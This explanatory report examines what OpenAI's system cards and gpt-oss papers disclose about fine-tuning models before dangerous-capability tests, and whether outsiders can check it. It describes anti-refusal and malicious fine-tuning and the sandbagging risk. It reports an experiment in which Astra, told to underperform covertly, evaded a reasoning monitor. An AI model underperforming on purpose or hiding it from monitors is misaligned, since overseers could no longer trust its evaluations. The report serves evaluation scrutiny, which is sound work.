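# What AI developers disclose about fine-tuning in dangerous-capability tests, and whether outsiders can check it

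## What an elicitation fine-tuning run is and what a reader needs to know about it

A dangerous-capability test measures how much an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, most often with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Nobody can safely test the harm itself, so developers use tasks that stand in for the difficult steps toward it. In a biology test, the model might have to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol. In a cybersecurity test, it might get a computer terminal and a capture-the-flag challenge, where it has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden string of text. Developers run the tests before they release a model and publish results in a system card, a public document on the model's safety tests that some developers call a model card or model report.

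The results inform decisions about safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, requires stronger protections before release for models that reach certain capability thresholds, the first of which is called High. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 would allow. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can remove bottlenecks that now limit attacks, for instance by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

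A developer that wants to release a model without those protections has to argue that the model falls below the threshold. OpenAI no longer argues this for its strongest models in these two domains. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High in both, and its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) places the Astra model at Critical, the next threshold up, in cybersecurity. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), so the definitions above are those of version 2, from April 2025.

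The argument matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and train further. A developer can monitor users and cut them off when a model runs on its own servers, but not once the weights are public. Users can also train the refusals away, so the case for release rests largely on the model lacking the dangerous ability. To support that case, a developer may try to make its own model as dangerous as possible, test it, and report that even this version fell short of that ability.

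### Why developers train a model before testing it

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, on far less material than the original training used. It is one form of elicitation, which means trying to get a model to show the most it can do. Other forms don't change the model's parameters. They include better prompts, access to tools, repeated attempts at the same question, and scaffolds, which are software that lets the model work through a long task in steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the government. Its paper *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research estimating that elicitation improves performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would, so a tester who skips elicitation will tend to underrate the model.

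METR, a nonprofit that grew out of the Alignment Research Center's testing team, gives three reasons in its elicitation guidelines (2024) for enhancing a model before measuring it. First, someone may modify the model if its developer publishes the weights, a thief steals them or an employee has access. Second, even if nobody can fine-tune the model, users will try many prompts and tools, and it is hard to predict what they will get it to do. Third, an outside evaluator may suspect that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the specific test tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability, and active elicitation makes that kind of deception harder. OpenAI bases its elicitation effort on the access outsiders will have. Its tests should approximate what the adversary in its threat model could extract, which means fine-tuning if the company plans to release the weights.

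Testers have not always been able to fine-tune the models they test. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC) early access to test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources on its own. ARC's testers "did not have the ability to fine-tune it", according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview, Beth Barnes described how her team at ARC worked around this. They corrected by hand the mistakes that they thought fine-tuning would remove. Sometimes the model produced several options and a person chose the most promising. Sometimes a person edited out a hallucination, a detail the model had made up, to see whether the model would then succeed or fail because of a deeper problem with its reasoning. A person also acted as the model's web browser, following its commands to click on things and describe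 them.

ARC found that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. That finding depended in part on the team's guesses about which mistakes training would fix. Barnes hoped that future testers would "just do the fine-tuning".

### Anti-refusal training and training for skill

OpenAI's researchers later ran elicitation fine-tuning on the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls the procedure malicious fine-tuning (MFT) because it imitates what a hostile user would do. It consists of anti-refusal training and training for capability in a particular domain.

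Developers train commercial models to refuse harmful requests, and a model that refuses a test question scores zero on it, even if it could have answered. Anti-refusal training removes these refusals by rewarding the model for complying, and developers call the result a helpful-only model. METR classes ethical refusals as "spurious" failures, which reveal little about a model's underlying ability and can probably be fixed with a small amount of fine-tuning. It is therefore reasonable to assume that outsiders with modest resources can do this training too.

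Domain training is harder. The developer gathers biology problems or hacking exercises and trains the model to do better at them, often with the tools an attacker would use. This training targets what METR calls "real" failures, such as not knowing a technical subject or reasoning badly about a tricky concept, where it is unclear whether more effort will help. Wallace and colleagues point out that fine-tuning for ordinary science or security work could raise the same abilities as a by-product.

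A developer could prompt the helpful-only model without training it further. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an analysis by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes this approach as convenient because one helpful-only model can be used for many tests. But some causes of weak performance may remain. For example, a model might sandbag (underperform on purpose) on only the few tasks that matter most, and general anti-refusal training might not cover those tasks. Training on the dangerous skill itself can remove the sandbagging, provided that the model also sandbags on the training tasks and that the training penalises it for doing so.

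Readers also need separate figures for how much of a score gain comes from fewer refusals and how much from greater ability. If a run raises a biology score from 0 to 40 percent, the model may have learned a lot of biology, or it may only have stopped refusing. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method, it asked for refusal rates before and after training, and for failures due to refusal to be separated from failures due to lack of ability.

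### Whose efforts the result is meant to bound

Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound on how a model will score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The developer picks the measure of risk, builds a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one or contains easier parts of it, elicits the model's best performance on the proxy, and extrapolates from that performance to the risk. Elicitation fine-tuning is part of the third step. Even with excellent training, the conclusion could be wrong if the proxy leaves out a skill that attackers need.

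Redwood Research calls the relevant kind of effort human-bounding elicitation, which sets an upper limit on the dangerous performance a human adversary could get from a model by using or modifying it. The developer's team stands in for the attackers, and the limit holds if the team is at least as capable as they are. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled, so the terrorists should not be able to get anything out of the model that the team cannot. Redwood uses a separate term, generalization-bounding elicitation, for estimating what a model might do when inputs in real use unlock dangerous behaviour.

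For fine-tuning, the upper-bound claim is that no realistic outsider could fine-tune the model to score higher than it did in the developer's own run, or to cross the danger threshold. The claim depends on which outsiders count as realistic. AISI notes that malicious actors vary widely in technical skill, domain knowledge and access to computing power. A developer's run may score higher than any lone amateur could achieve but lower than a well-funded company or a state could, so nobody can judge the claim until the developer says which outsiders it has in mind.

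The comparison also goes out of date as methods improve. Redwood Research limits its argument to "stationary" deployments, in which neither the model nor its surroundings change. It doubts that any developer could find a stand-in for the whole machine-learning research community, whose new methods might make an open model much more dangerous over time. A developer can rerun the tests as methods improve and act on the results if the model has stayed on its own servers, but it cannot take back published weights. Barnes saw a related difficulty in 2023, when her team hoped to give auditors a set budget for enhancing a model and to base the evaluation on the enhanced version. She expected this to become hard when tools and methods improve quickly, since a model's capabilities "might be very different in a year" without any action by the labs.

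### Why a low score proves little by itself

A test score is normally a lower bound on ability. If a model solves 40 out of 100 problems without luck or memorised answers, it can solve at least 40. It may have failed the other 60 because it lacks the ability or because the tester didn't bring that ability out. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 conference paper on elicitation methods, notes that people have drawn hidden abilities out of models in numerous cases, sometimes long after release.

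In its framework, OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. AI Lab Watch objects in its commentary on the policy, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities". The two statements are compatible, because a score alone is a lower bound and supports an upper bound only if the developer can also argue that it tried harder and more skilfully than any realistic outsider will, with a safety margin for whatever it missed.

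That argument is weakest when the training was too short or ineffective, since such a run can produce the same score as a truly limited model, even if nobody cheated. Suppose a score of 60 would indicate danger, and the developer stops training at 50 while the score is still climbing. The system card will truthfully report a result below the threshold, but an outsider who continues the training might reach 65. In most AI research, a poor training run embarrasses the people who did it because a low score looks bad, but in a dangerous-capability test a low score is welcome.

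METR proposed that evaluators deal with this by declaring that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin is large enough. Ideally, a second team would then try to beat their score. METR offered its guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation using them. Readers also have to take the evaluators' word for the declaration unless they can see what the evaluators did.

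### The facts a reader needs

To judge the effort independently, a reader needs the following facts about a run.

| Fact | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Source of the training data | An outsider with better material than the developer used, such as problems written by specialists, could teach the model more. |
| Size of the training data | A small set may run out of things to teach before the model reaches its limit. |
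| Closeness of the data to the test | Distant material may leave the tested skill untouched, while the test's own questions would inflate the score through memorisation. |
| Training budget | The compute spent, in GPU-hours, operations or money, shows which outsiders could afford to match or exceed the run. |
| Training method | Some methods bring out an ability more reliably than others, so a poor choice can leave it hidden. |
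| Stopping rule | A criterion fixed in advance gives some assurance that the developer did not stop at a convenient score. |
| Shape of the score curve | A curve that is still rising at the end means that more of the same training would probably have raised the score. |
| Threshold | Without the score that would count as dangerous, nobody can tell a wide margin from a near miss. |

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), researchers trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a small number of high-quality demonstrations often recovered the locked abilities, even when the demonstrations came from a restricted domain. When the researchers had no demonstrations but could judge the model's answers, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) often worked as well, though somewhat less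 reliably. Using a lot of compute therefore doesn't show that a run was thorough, since a few good examples may achieve more than many GPU-hours on poor ones. However, these models already had the locked abilities, and teaching a model biology it never learned probably takes much more than a few demonstrations. The researchers also caution that their locks differ from elicitation failures that arise naturally.

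The similarity of the training tasks to the test is the hardest of these facts to weigh, because the tasks can be too similar or too different. METR recommends that testers improve the model on a development set of tasks and then score it on a separate test set. If the development score is much higher, the model may have overfitted, meaning that it has adapted to the development tasks in ways that do not carry over to the test. Overfitting can even lower the test score, so METR suggests also trying a version with less of this training. If a developer used the lowered score to claim an upper bound on the model's capability, that would also make the model look safer than it is.

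A curve of test scores that flattens as fine-tuning continues is reassuring only if the reader also knows what data and training method were used. Scores can also level off because the model has learned all it can from the training set or because the training was badly set up.

Policies describe dangerous-capability thresholds in words, but tests produce numbers, so developers have to decide which results suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. OpenAI sets these levels of performance in advance and calls them "indicative thresholds", although its final decision also rests on "holistic judgment". Readers who see the score but not the indicative threshold cannot check how the developer interpreted the score.

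Professional reviewers have asked for similar information. The requests METR marked as most urgent in 2025 included biology training data closer to a key test, the compute, expertise and data that OpenAI assumed a poorly resourced attacker would have, and clear criteria for classing a model as High. METR also wanted plots of how scores change when a model uses more computation to answer. These are separate from plots for training, and they matter because an outsider can spend money on longer or repeated attempts as well as on fine-tuning.

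## What system cards have said about elicitation fine-tuning

OpenAI reused much of its wording about elicitation across five system cards published between February 2025 and September 2026, so changes in the wording are easy to trace. When OpenAI describes its methods in these cards, it mentions its training in a phrase at most, and the most informative of those phrases dates from April 2025. Readers can't infer from these cards how Anthropic, Google DeepMind or the makers of open-weight models run their tests, because those developers follow their own policies.

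### What OpenAI's policy promises

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for testing every model it covers at the highest-capability settings, with the best available scaffolds, and in a version that almost never refuses the test questions. Such a version may have to be a separate variant of the model. Fine-tuning appears only in a parenthesis, as a measure for models whose weights OpenAI plans to release. For models that stay on the company's servers, the policy leaves OpenAI to decide whether to train the model to be more skilled.

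Customers can also fine-tune a closed model if its developer offers that as a service. Under OpenAI's policy, enabling fine-tuning, like releasing weights, can count as a significant change that makes an earlier assessment out of date, and OpenAI then has to assess the model again. But according to a footnote, when OpenAI itself fine-tunes, distils or compresses a model that it has already judged to be below High, the new version ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless the company has reason to believe that its capability has risen significantly. The footnote's presumption that fine-tuning usually won't carry a model over the threshold is sensible for routine updates, but an elicitation run is meant to find out whether it can.

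OpenAI promises less about publication than about testing. For major releases, it will publish the scope of the tests, the capability evaluations in each category, its reasoning for the release, and any other decisive context about the model's development. It may redact or summarise this information to protect intellectual property or safety. The list does not include training data, a training budget or a stopping rule. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, receives a separate Capabilities Report with any observations that should affect how the group interprets the scores. The details of a fine-tuning run could therefore strongly influence the release decision without appearing in the public system card.

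In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements. It repeats the view that a single round of elicitation gives a lower bound. It also says that, as a precaution, OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that they had, because it could not rule this out. When announcing the document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

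This cautious practice reduces the need for elicitation fine-tuning. If a developer concedes that a model is High and applies the safeguards, it needs an upper bound on the model's capabilities only for thresholds it still says the model has not reached.

### The cards of early 2025

In early 2025 OpenAI was still arguing that its models fell short of High. Deep research, a ChatGPT tool for long research tasks on the web, ran on an early version of the o3 model. OpenAI assessed it under the previous version of the framework, which rated risks from Low to Critical and allowed release only at Medium or below. It rated deep research Medium for chemical and biological threats, but wrote that several tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would have been High. A modest failure of elicitation could therefore have made the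 difference between a Medium and a High rating.

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) says the company aims to test models that represent the "worst known case", using "custom post-training, scaffolding, and prompting". (Post-training covers everything done to a model after its first, largest phase of training, including fine-tuning.) This is the strongest statement of intent in the five cards. But slightly earlier in the card, OpenAI lists the methods it used for the evaluations and mentions only custom scaffolding and prompting.

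The card describes one specially prepared version of the model, which OpenAI calls "pre-mitigation". This version went through a different post-training procedure from the product, lacked the product's additional safety training, and was used only for research. The "custom post-training" may refer only to this procedure, or OpenAI may also have trained the model on biology or hacking problems. The card doesn't specify which, and it doesn't disclose the training data, the amount of data, the training budget or the stopping rule. OpenAI discloses more about the product's training, which used reinforcement learning on new browsing datasets. The tasks ranged from questions with checkable answers to open-ended ones that another model graded against a rubric.

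Leaving out safety training differs from anti-refusal training, although both produce a model that complies. A developer can avoid teaching the model to refuse, while an outsider with downloaded weights has to start from the finished model and train the refusals away, which may damage other abilities. A version that never had safety training is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a model whose refusals were removed very successfully, but testing it doesn't show what further training in biology would add.

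OpenAI was cautious in a different way in its cybersecurity tests. Deep research could browse the web, so it sometimes found published solutions to the hacking challenges it was supposed to solve. OpenAI reported that no model reached High even when it counted the attempts affected by these leaks. Including successes from these attempts raises the capability estimate without any training, but only for challenges whose solutions the model found.

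The card for GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's largest language model, came out two days later. OpenAI (2025) listed "custom scaffolding and prompting" as its elicitation methods and did not mention post-training. It warned that more prompting or fine-tuning could bring out behaviour beyond what it had observed, and this warning appears in nearly identical words in all five cards. In its discussion of the hacking challenges, OpenAI quoted scores of 53 percent at high-school level, 16 percent at collegiate level and 2 percent at professional level for the post-mitigation model, the version with safety training. It rated the cybersecurity risk Low.

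OpenAI may have seen little reason to do more. It did not regard GPT-4.5 as a frontier model, and the model scored below o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of the company's dangerous-capability tests. But those scores depend on the elicitation each model received, so they cannot show how GPT-4.5 would have responded to training.

The card for o3 and o4-mini followed in April 2025, the first under the current framework. In the most informative sentence of the series, OpenAI (2025) listed "custom post-training (e.g., to create a 'helpful-only' model)" among its methods. This shows that OpenAI trained a variant for testing and what at least one such variant was for, but the "e.g." leaves open whether there were others.

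The helpful-only variant was needed because the versions of o3 and o4-mini meant for release refused every step of operational planning on long-form questions about five stages of making a biological weapon. The helpful-only versions scored above 20 percent at each stage. On open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, helpful-only o3 with web access was the only model to beat the 42 percent median score of 19 scientists with PhDs, but it stayed below the experts' consensus score of 54 percent.

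OpenAI also measured how much help the models needed. It built a simulated network for a small online retailer and asked the models to break in and steal data. It ran the exercise 30 times each with no help, with a rough plan, and with part of the solution code. Both o3 and o4-mini failed every time without help and with the plan, but succeeded fairly often with the code. This resembles the corrections Barnes's team made to GPT-4 by hand in 2023, though it is more systematic because the amount of help is fixed. The results give some sense of how far the models were from completing the task unaided. OpenAI did not report testing whether fine-tuning could close that gap.

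OpenAI concluded from this evidence that o3 and o4-mini fell short of High in both biology and cybersecurity. o3 had solved 59 percent of the professional-level hacking challenges and o4-mini 41 percent, with twelve attempts at each. OpenAI judged these results insufficient but did not state alongside the scores what percentage would have been enough.

### The cards of 2026

By March 2026, the sentence on methods no longer mentioned post-training. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it reads "a variety of elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats this wording in September. This version is the least informative in the series because it would be true of almost any serious test.

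The Astra card's list of methods is also incomplete. Later in the card, OpenAI reports results from "a new helpful-only model", which the list does not mention. The absence of the phrase from the cards for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking is therefore poor evidence that no special training took place.

By then, OpenAI was also treating GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in both biology and cybersecurity, though it could not be certain that the model had the relevant cybersecurity skills. The model had passed both of the simulated break-ins that o3 failed a year earlier. Astra met the higher Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It scored 100 percent on a public benchmark that tests whether models can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, though OpenAI suspects that exposure to old vulnerabilities inflated the score. A lower bound on capability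 is enough to show that a model meets a threshold, because if the model already does so with ordinary prompting, further training could only confirm the finding.

To assess whether a model has High capability in biology, OpenAI now relies on a calculation rather than training. It counts every refusal as a correct answer and reports the result beside the ordinary score, calling it "a conservative upper bound on performance". On 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 38 correctly, a score of 63.33 percent, well below the indicative threshold of 80 percent. Counting as correct another 16 questions that it had refused or only partly answered raised the score to 90 percent. GPT-5.4 Thinking also crossed the threshold only after this adjustment.

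Counting refusals as correct answers gives the only upper bound in the cards that a reader can check by hand. The method involves no training, so it needs no training data, budget or stopping rule. It limits how much removing refusals could raise the score on that test, provided that the model would do no better on the questions it had already answered. Training in biology might well improve those answers, and the calculation does not limit that gain. The method also makes models harder to compare, since a model that refused every question would score 100 percent. OpenAI noted that Astra refused more often than earlier models on some tests, and attributed most of the large jumps in its reported scores to safety training.

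Outside testers may handle refusals differently. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra before release and left refused questions out of the total. By that method, Astra would score about 86 percent, with 38 correct answers on the 44 questions it didn't refuse. Either method is defensible, but a reader who sees only the final percentage needs to know which was used.

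OpenAI still argues that Astra falls below the Critical threshold in biology. A model reaches that threshold if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out every step of making a biological weapon without human intervention. The framework would require OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company ran four tests of biological prediction and design, found that Astra fell short on all of them, and concluded that it need not treat the model as Critical.

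OpenAI often trains its models to refuse requests in the areas these tests cover, so it also used the helpful-only version. It reports separate scores for both versions on three of the four tests. In predicting how mutations change a well-studied human protein, ordinary Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35, against a threshold of 0.60. In predicting how well certain coronaviruses enter mammalian cells, they scored 0.42 and 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. On the third test, which concerns the evolution of viruses that infect bacteria and where lower scores are better, they scored 13.13 and 12.58, against a threshold of 9.40. Removing refusals made little difference, so refusals probably don't explain why Astra missed the thresholds. Astra came closest to the threshold on the fourth test, scoring 0.528 against 0.600 at predicting how well variants of a viral shell would assemble.

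For that last task, OpenAI gave the model 5,000 labelled examples, software tools and web search, which is generous elicitation by the standards of the 2025 cards. The model could use the examples while working on the task, but OpenAI does not report training Astra itself on such problems. The biology section also does not explain how OpenAI made the helpful-only version. An outsider with the weights could try domain training, and a margin of 0.07 is hard to interpret without knowing how much such training usually adds.

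A model can score low on a test because of the test's format, and this may have happened on a protein-binding test that OpenAI has since retired. In each problem, the model saw five candidate proteins and was not told that exactly one would bind to a target. Both versions of Astra scored 0.0 percent, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6 percent. If a single correct pick earned full credit, picking one candidate at random would score about 20 percent. Astra's zero therefore suggests that it chose the wrong number of candidates or struggled with some other feature of the format, and is weak evidence about its knowledge of proteins. OpenAI retired the test partly because some interim versions of the model had worked out the number of binders from the name of a variable, which could have raised their scores.

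The Astra card also contains evidence that prompting alone may miss an ability. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of its deliberately wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

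Astra did this under instruction, so the experiment does not show that it held back in the real tests, but it does make a low score less reassuring. The adjustment for refusals would not correct for deliberately wrong answers, because they are not refusals. OpenAI's framework lists two possible responses to sandbagging: an elicitation method that overcomes it, or a conservative upper bound on how the model would score if it were not sandbagging. Redwood Research has argued that training on the tested skill could be such a method. OpenAI does not mention such training in its account of the biology tests.

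Two months later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates biology tests for High from those for Critical in the same way. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, so the claim to have stayed below Critical still matters in biology.

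SecureBio again tested the larger model before release, including an unreleased "railfree" variant that had no biological safeguards. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), all the variants shared the same checkpoint, or saved state of the model. An early variant, tested without the external filters that normally screen for dangerous biology, rarely refused requests in a test about evading the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Refusal rates can evidently change this much within weeks. SecureBio had 18 days between first access and its final report, which leaves little time for an outside team to plan a serious training run as well as test the model.

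### How the disclosures changed

The table covers the five cards whose wording on methods can be compared. "Not stated" means that the passages where OpenAI describes its elicitation methods and results don't say whether it trained the model for the tests, though it may still have done so.

| Model and date | Did OpenAI fine-tune it for the tests? | Was it only anti-refusal training? | Training data | Data size | Training budget | Stopping rule |
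|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research, February 2025 | Custom post-training named as an aim | Not stated; the one variant described lacked safety training | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Yes | Not stated; a helpful-only model is the only example | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
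| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | It tested a helpful-only version | Not stated; no other variant described | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The four columns on the right are the same in every row, so OpenAI had no training details to remove. It
removed the acknowledgement, in its general account of methods, that it had trained a model for the tests. One possible reason is the pace of releases. OpenAI's framework explains that the company can now deploy better models more often and therefore needs evaluations that scale, with deeper investigations from time to time. A custom training run for every model is hard to fit into that schedule, whereas counting refusals takes very little work.

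OpenAI's disclosures improved in other ways. In the o3 card, it compared most biology scores with those of human experts but did not say what score would be dangerous. In the Astra card, it gives a numerical threshold for every biology test and explains how it chose the number. It also acknowledges that the thresholds for three of the Critical tests were difficult to set, and that it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The card reports scores with and without refusals. A reader in 2026 can therefore tell how far a model was from the threshold much better than a reader in 2025 could, but has no better way to judge how hard OpenAI tried to get the model to reach it.

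OpenAI is usually precise about testing effort when no training is involved. The o3 card gives the number of attempts per hacking challenge and the tools the model had. The GPT-5.4 card reports that Irregular, an outside security firm, allowed the model up to 1,000 turns per challenge and condensed its working memory every 100,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text). With these figures, another tester could repeat the exercise or make a greater effort. The equivalent figures for a fine-tuning run would be the number of examples and the hours of computing.

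All five cards cover closed models, which the framework does not call for training in the dangerous skill, so the cards' lack of detail about such training is consistent with the policy. The condition for fine-tuning did apply when OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, and the company published a separate paper on that training. Whether the policy calls for the most demanding test thus depends on how a model is released. This works as long as closed weights are not stolen, since a thief who copied Astra's weights could fine-tune them as freely as anyone can fine-tune gpt-oss. OpenAI relies on its security controls to prevent such a theft and has published no estimate of what the thief could achieve.

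## What OpenAI published about fine-tuning gpt-oss

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, OpenAI tested whether an outsider could train the models past the High threshold. It described this work in a paper on malicious fine-tuning by Wallace and colleagues and in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Together, the two documents name training datasets and describe an imagined attacker, which OpenAI's five system cards for closed models do not do.

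Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. Developers of other open-weight models had recently estimated the potential for harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe prompts, but users can train a model to stop refusing. Wallace and colleagues left out AI self-improvement, the third category in OpenAI's framework, because they thought the model was far from the framework's High level and unlikely to get much closer with a little extra training. They used a near-final version of the model, whereas the model card covers the released one, so the scores in the two documents don't match exactly.

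### The simulated attacker

The attacker in the paper is a person or group with expertise in machine learning, strong software for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect training material on dangerous skills, and a large computing budget, for example "7 figures USD in GPU hours". The attacker can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but can do a lot of further training on a finished one. To simulate this attacker, Wallace and colleagues used the software OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models, and few real attackers would have better tools. They kept gpt-oss at its highest reasoning effort in both training and testing.

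The seven-figure budget is vague. According to OpenAI, the training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $4.2 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. An attacker with $1 million could buy about a quarter of that computing time, and one with $9 million could buy more than double it. The second attacker could therefore pay for the original run, and only a lack of data and expertise would prevent them from building an equal model.

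Wallace and colleagues add that assembling some of the biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has. They think this helps estimate an upper bound on what a novice could gain. But it offers limited reassurance, because the High threshold in biology concerns help for novices, and a novice could use a dangerous model that someone else trained. Wallace and colleagues also note that people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models. An expert could share a biology-trained version in the same way.

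### Training away the refusals

The first stage was anti-refusal training with reinforcement learning. Refusals of unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero. After mild adjustments to the training settings, the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Removing refusals therefore doesn't necessarily damage the model's other abilities. OpenAI says in the model card that it made helpful-only versions of other recent models by the same process, most recently for ChatGPT agent, a tool that carries out tasks on the web. That is more than it disclosed about helpful-only models in the system cards for GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-6 Astra.

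### Training for biology

The team then trained the model to answer biology questions while using a web browser. The released gpt-oss could already browse, but the team tried to improve its browsing because OpenAI had shown in earlier work that browsing substantially raises scores on biological-risk tests. During training, the model alternated between reasoning, calling the browser and reading the results.

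Wallace and colleagues took some of the training material from public datasets: BioLP-bench (a test of understanding laboratory protocols), the biology questions in GPQA, the biology and chemistry questions in WMDP (a test of hazardous knowledge) and the cloning problems in LAB-Bench (a collection of biology research tasks). They added internal OpenAI datasets: one on biology translation, others with multiple-choice questions on organic chemistry, and one with brainstorming about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists pick up at the bench and rarely write down. The brainstorming dataset came from work with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. The training mix also included the browsing data used to train deep research and the data from the anti-refusal stage.

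The last set of training data was synthetic. Early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind human experts at debugging protocols, so the team had o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them. This is sensible elicitation practice because it targets the skill that is keeping the model below the threshold.

### How close the biology model came

OpenAI ran four internal biology tests on the fine-tuned model. The comparisons below come from the paper, except where the model card gives an additional baseline or a different result.

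| Test | What the model has to do | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about five stages of creating a biological threat | About 20 percent | Above | Below |
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on obscure know-how and troubleshooting | 80 percent for the experts' consensus; 63 percent for the 80th-percentile expert | Below the consensus, above the 80th percentile | One point above in the paper, below in the model card |
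| ProtocolQA | Find mistakes in published laboratory protocols | 54 percent; median expert 42 percent | Below both | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find mistakes in protocols that experts wrote from their own laboratory work | 36.4 percent, the 80th percentile of 12 experts | Below | Below |

The released model scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the expert baseline. Refusals had little effect on the other three tests. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to anti-refusal training and the browsing tool, so the specialised biology data added comparatively little. Perhaps gpt-oss had already learned most of what such data could teach it, in which case an attacker with better data would gain little. But the data may instead have been too scarce or too poor to teach it more, and then better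 data could help an attacker a lot.

Some of the training material was closely related to the tests. ProtocolQA belongs to the same LAB-Bench collection as the cloning problems, and Gryphon Scientific helped create tacit-knowledge material for both training and testing. If this had any effect, it probably raised the scores, which would overstate the model's danger rather than understate it. The model still fell short at debugging protocols.

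OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench partly because a model might already know the answers to other tests from the web. Scientists with PhDs wrote out protocols they had used themselves, changed several steps if a protocol came from a publication, and described an error and the failed result. The set has 52 protocols with three questions each. It tests hands-on lab knowledge better than ProtocolQA does, though 12 experts answering one question per protocol is little data on which to base a threshold.

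The ProtocolQA results had also changed since the o3 system card. In April, helpful-only o3 beat the median expert, but in August no model did, including o3. According to METR, OpenAI had in the meantime fixed a version of the test that overestimated performance and rerun all the models. The 54 percent baseline is described differently in the two August documents. In the paper it is the 80th-percentile expert's score, and in the model card it is the experts' consensus. Those are different quantities, and readers can't tell from the documents which label is right.

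OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was below High largely because the fine-tuned model scored below o3 on most tests, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. This argument depends on the judgement about o3 being right, but METR noted that o3 had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubted the judgement. In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model*, he gave gpt-oss perhaps a 25 percent chance of counting as High in retrospect, and o3 a 35 percent chance. He was fairly happy with the tests but didn't accept that they ruled out High.

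The fine-tuned model came closer to o3 in SecureBio's tests. On four of SecureBio's benchmarks, covering human pathogens, molecular biology, virology and rare expert knowledge, it did about as well as o3 on average. It scored roughly three to five points higher than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio also ran longer design tasks and questioned the model by hand. OpenAI reports that, across the whole assessment, gpt-oss remained below o3 in reliability and depth.

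The team also had the model answer each multiple-choice question several times and took the most common answer. This didn't raise its scores, so this method is probably not an easy way for an attacker to get better answers from the model.

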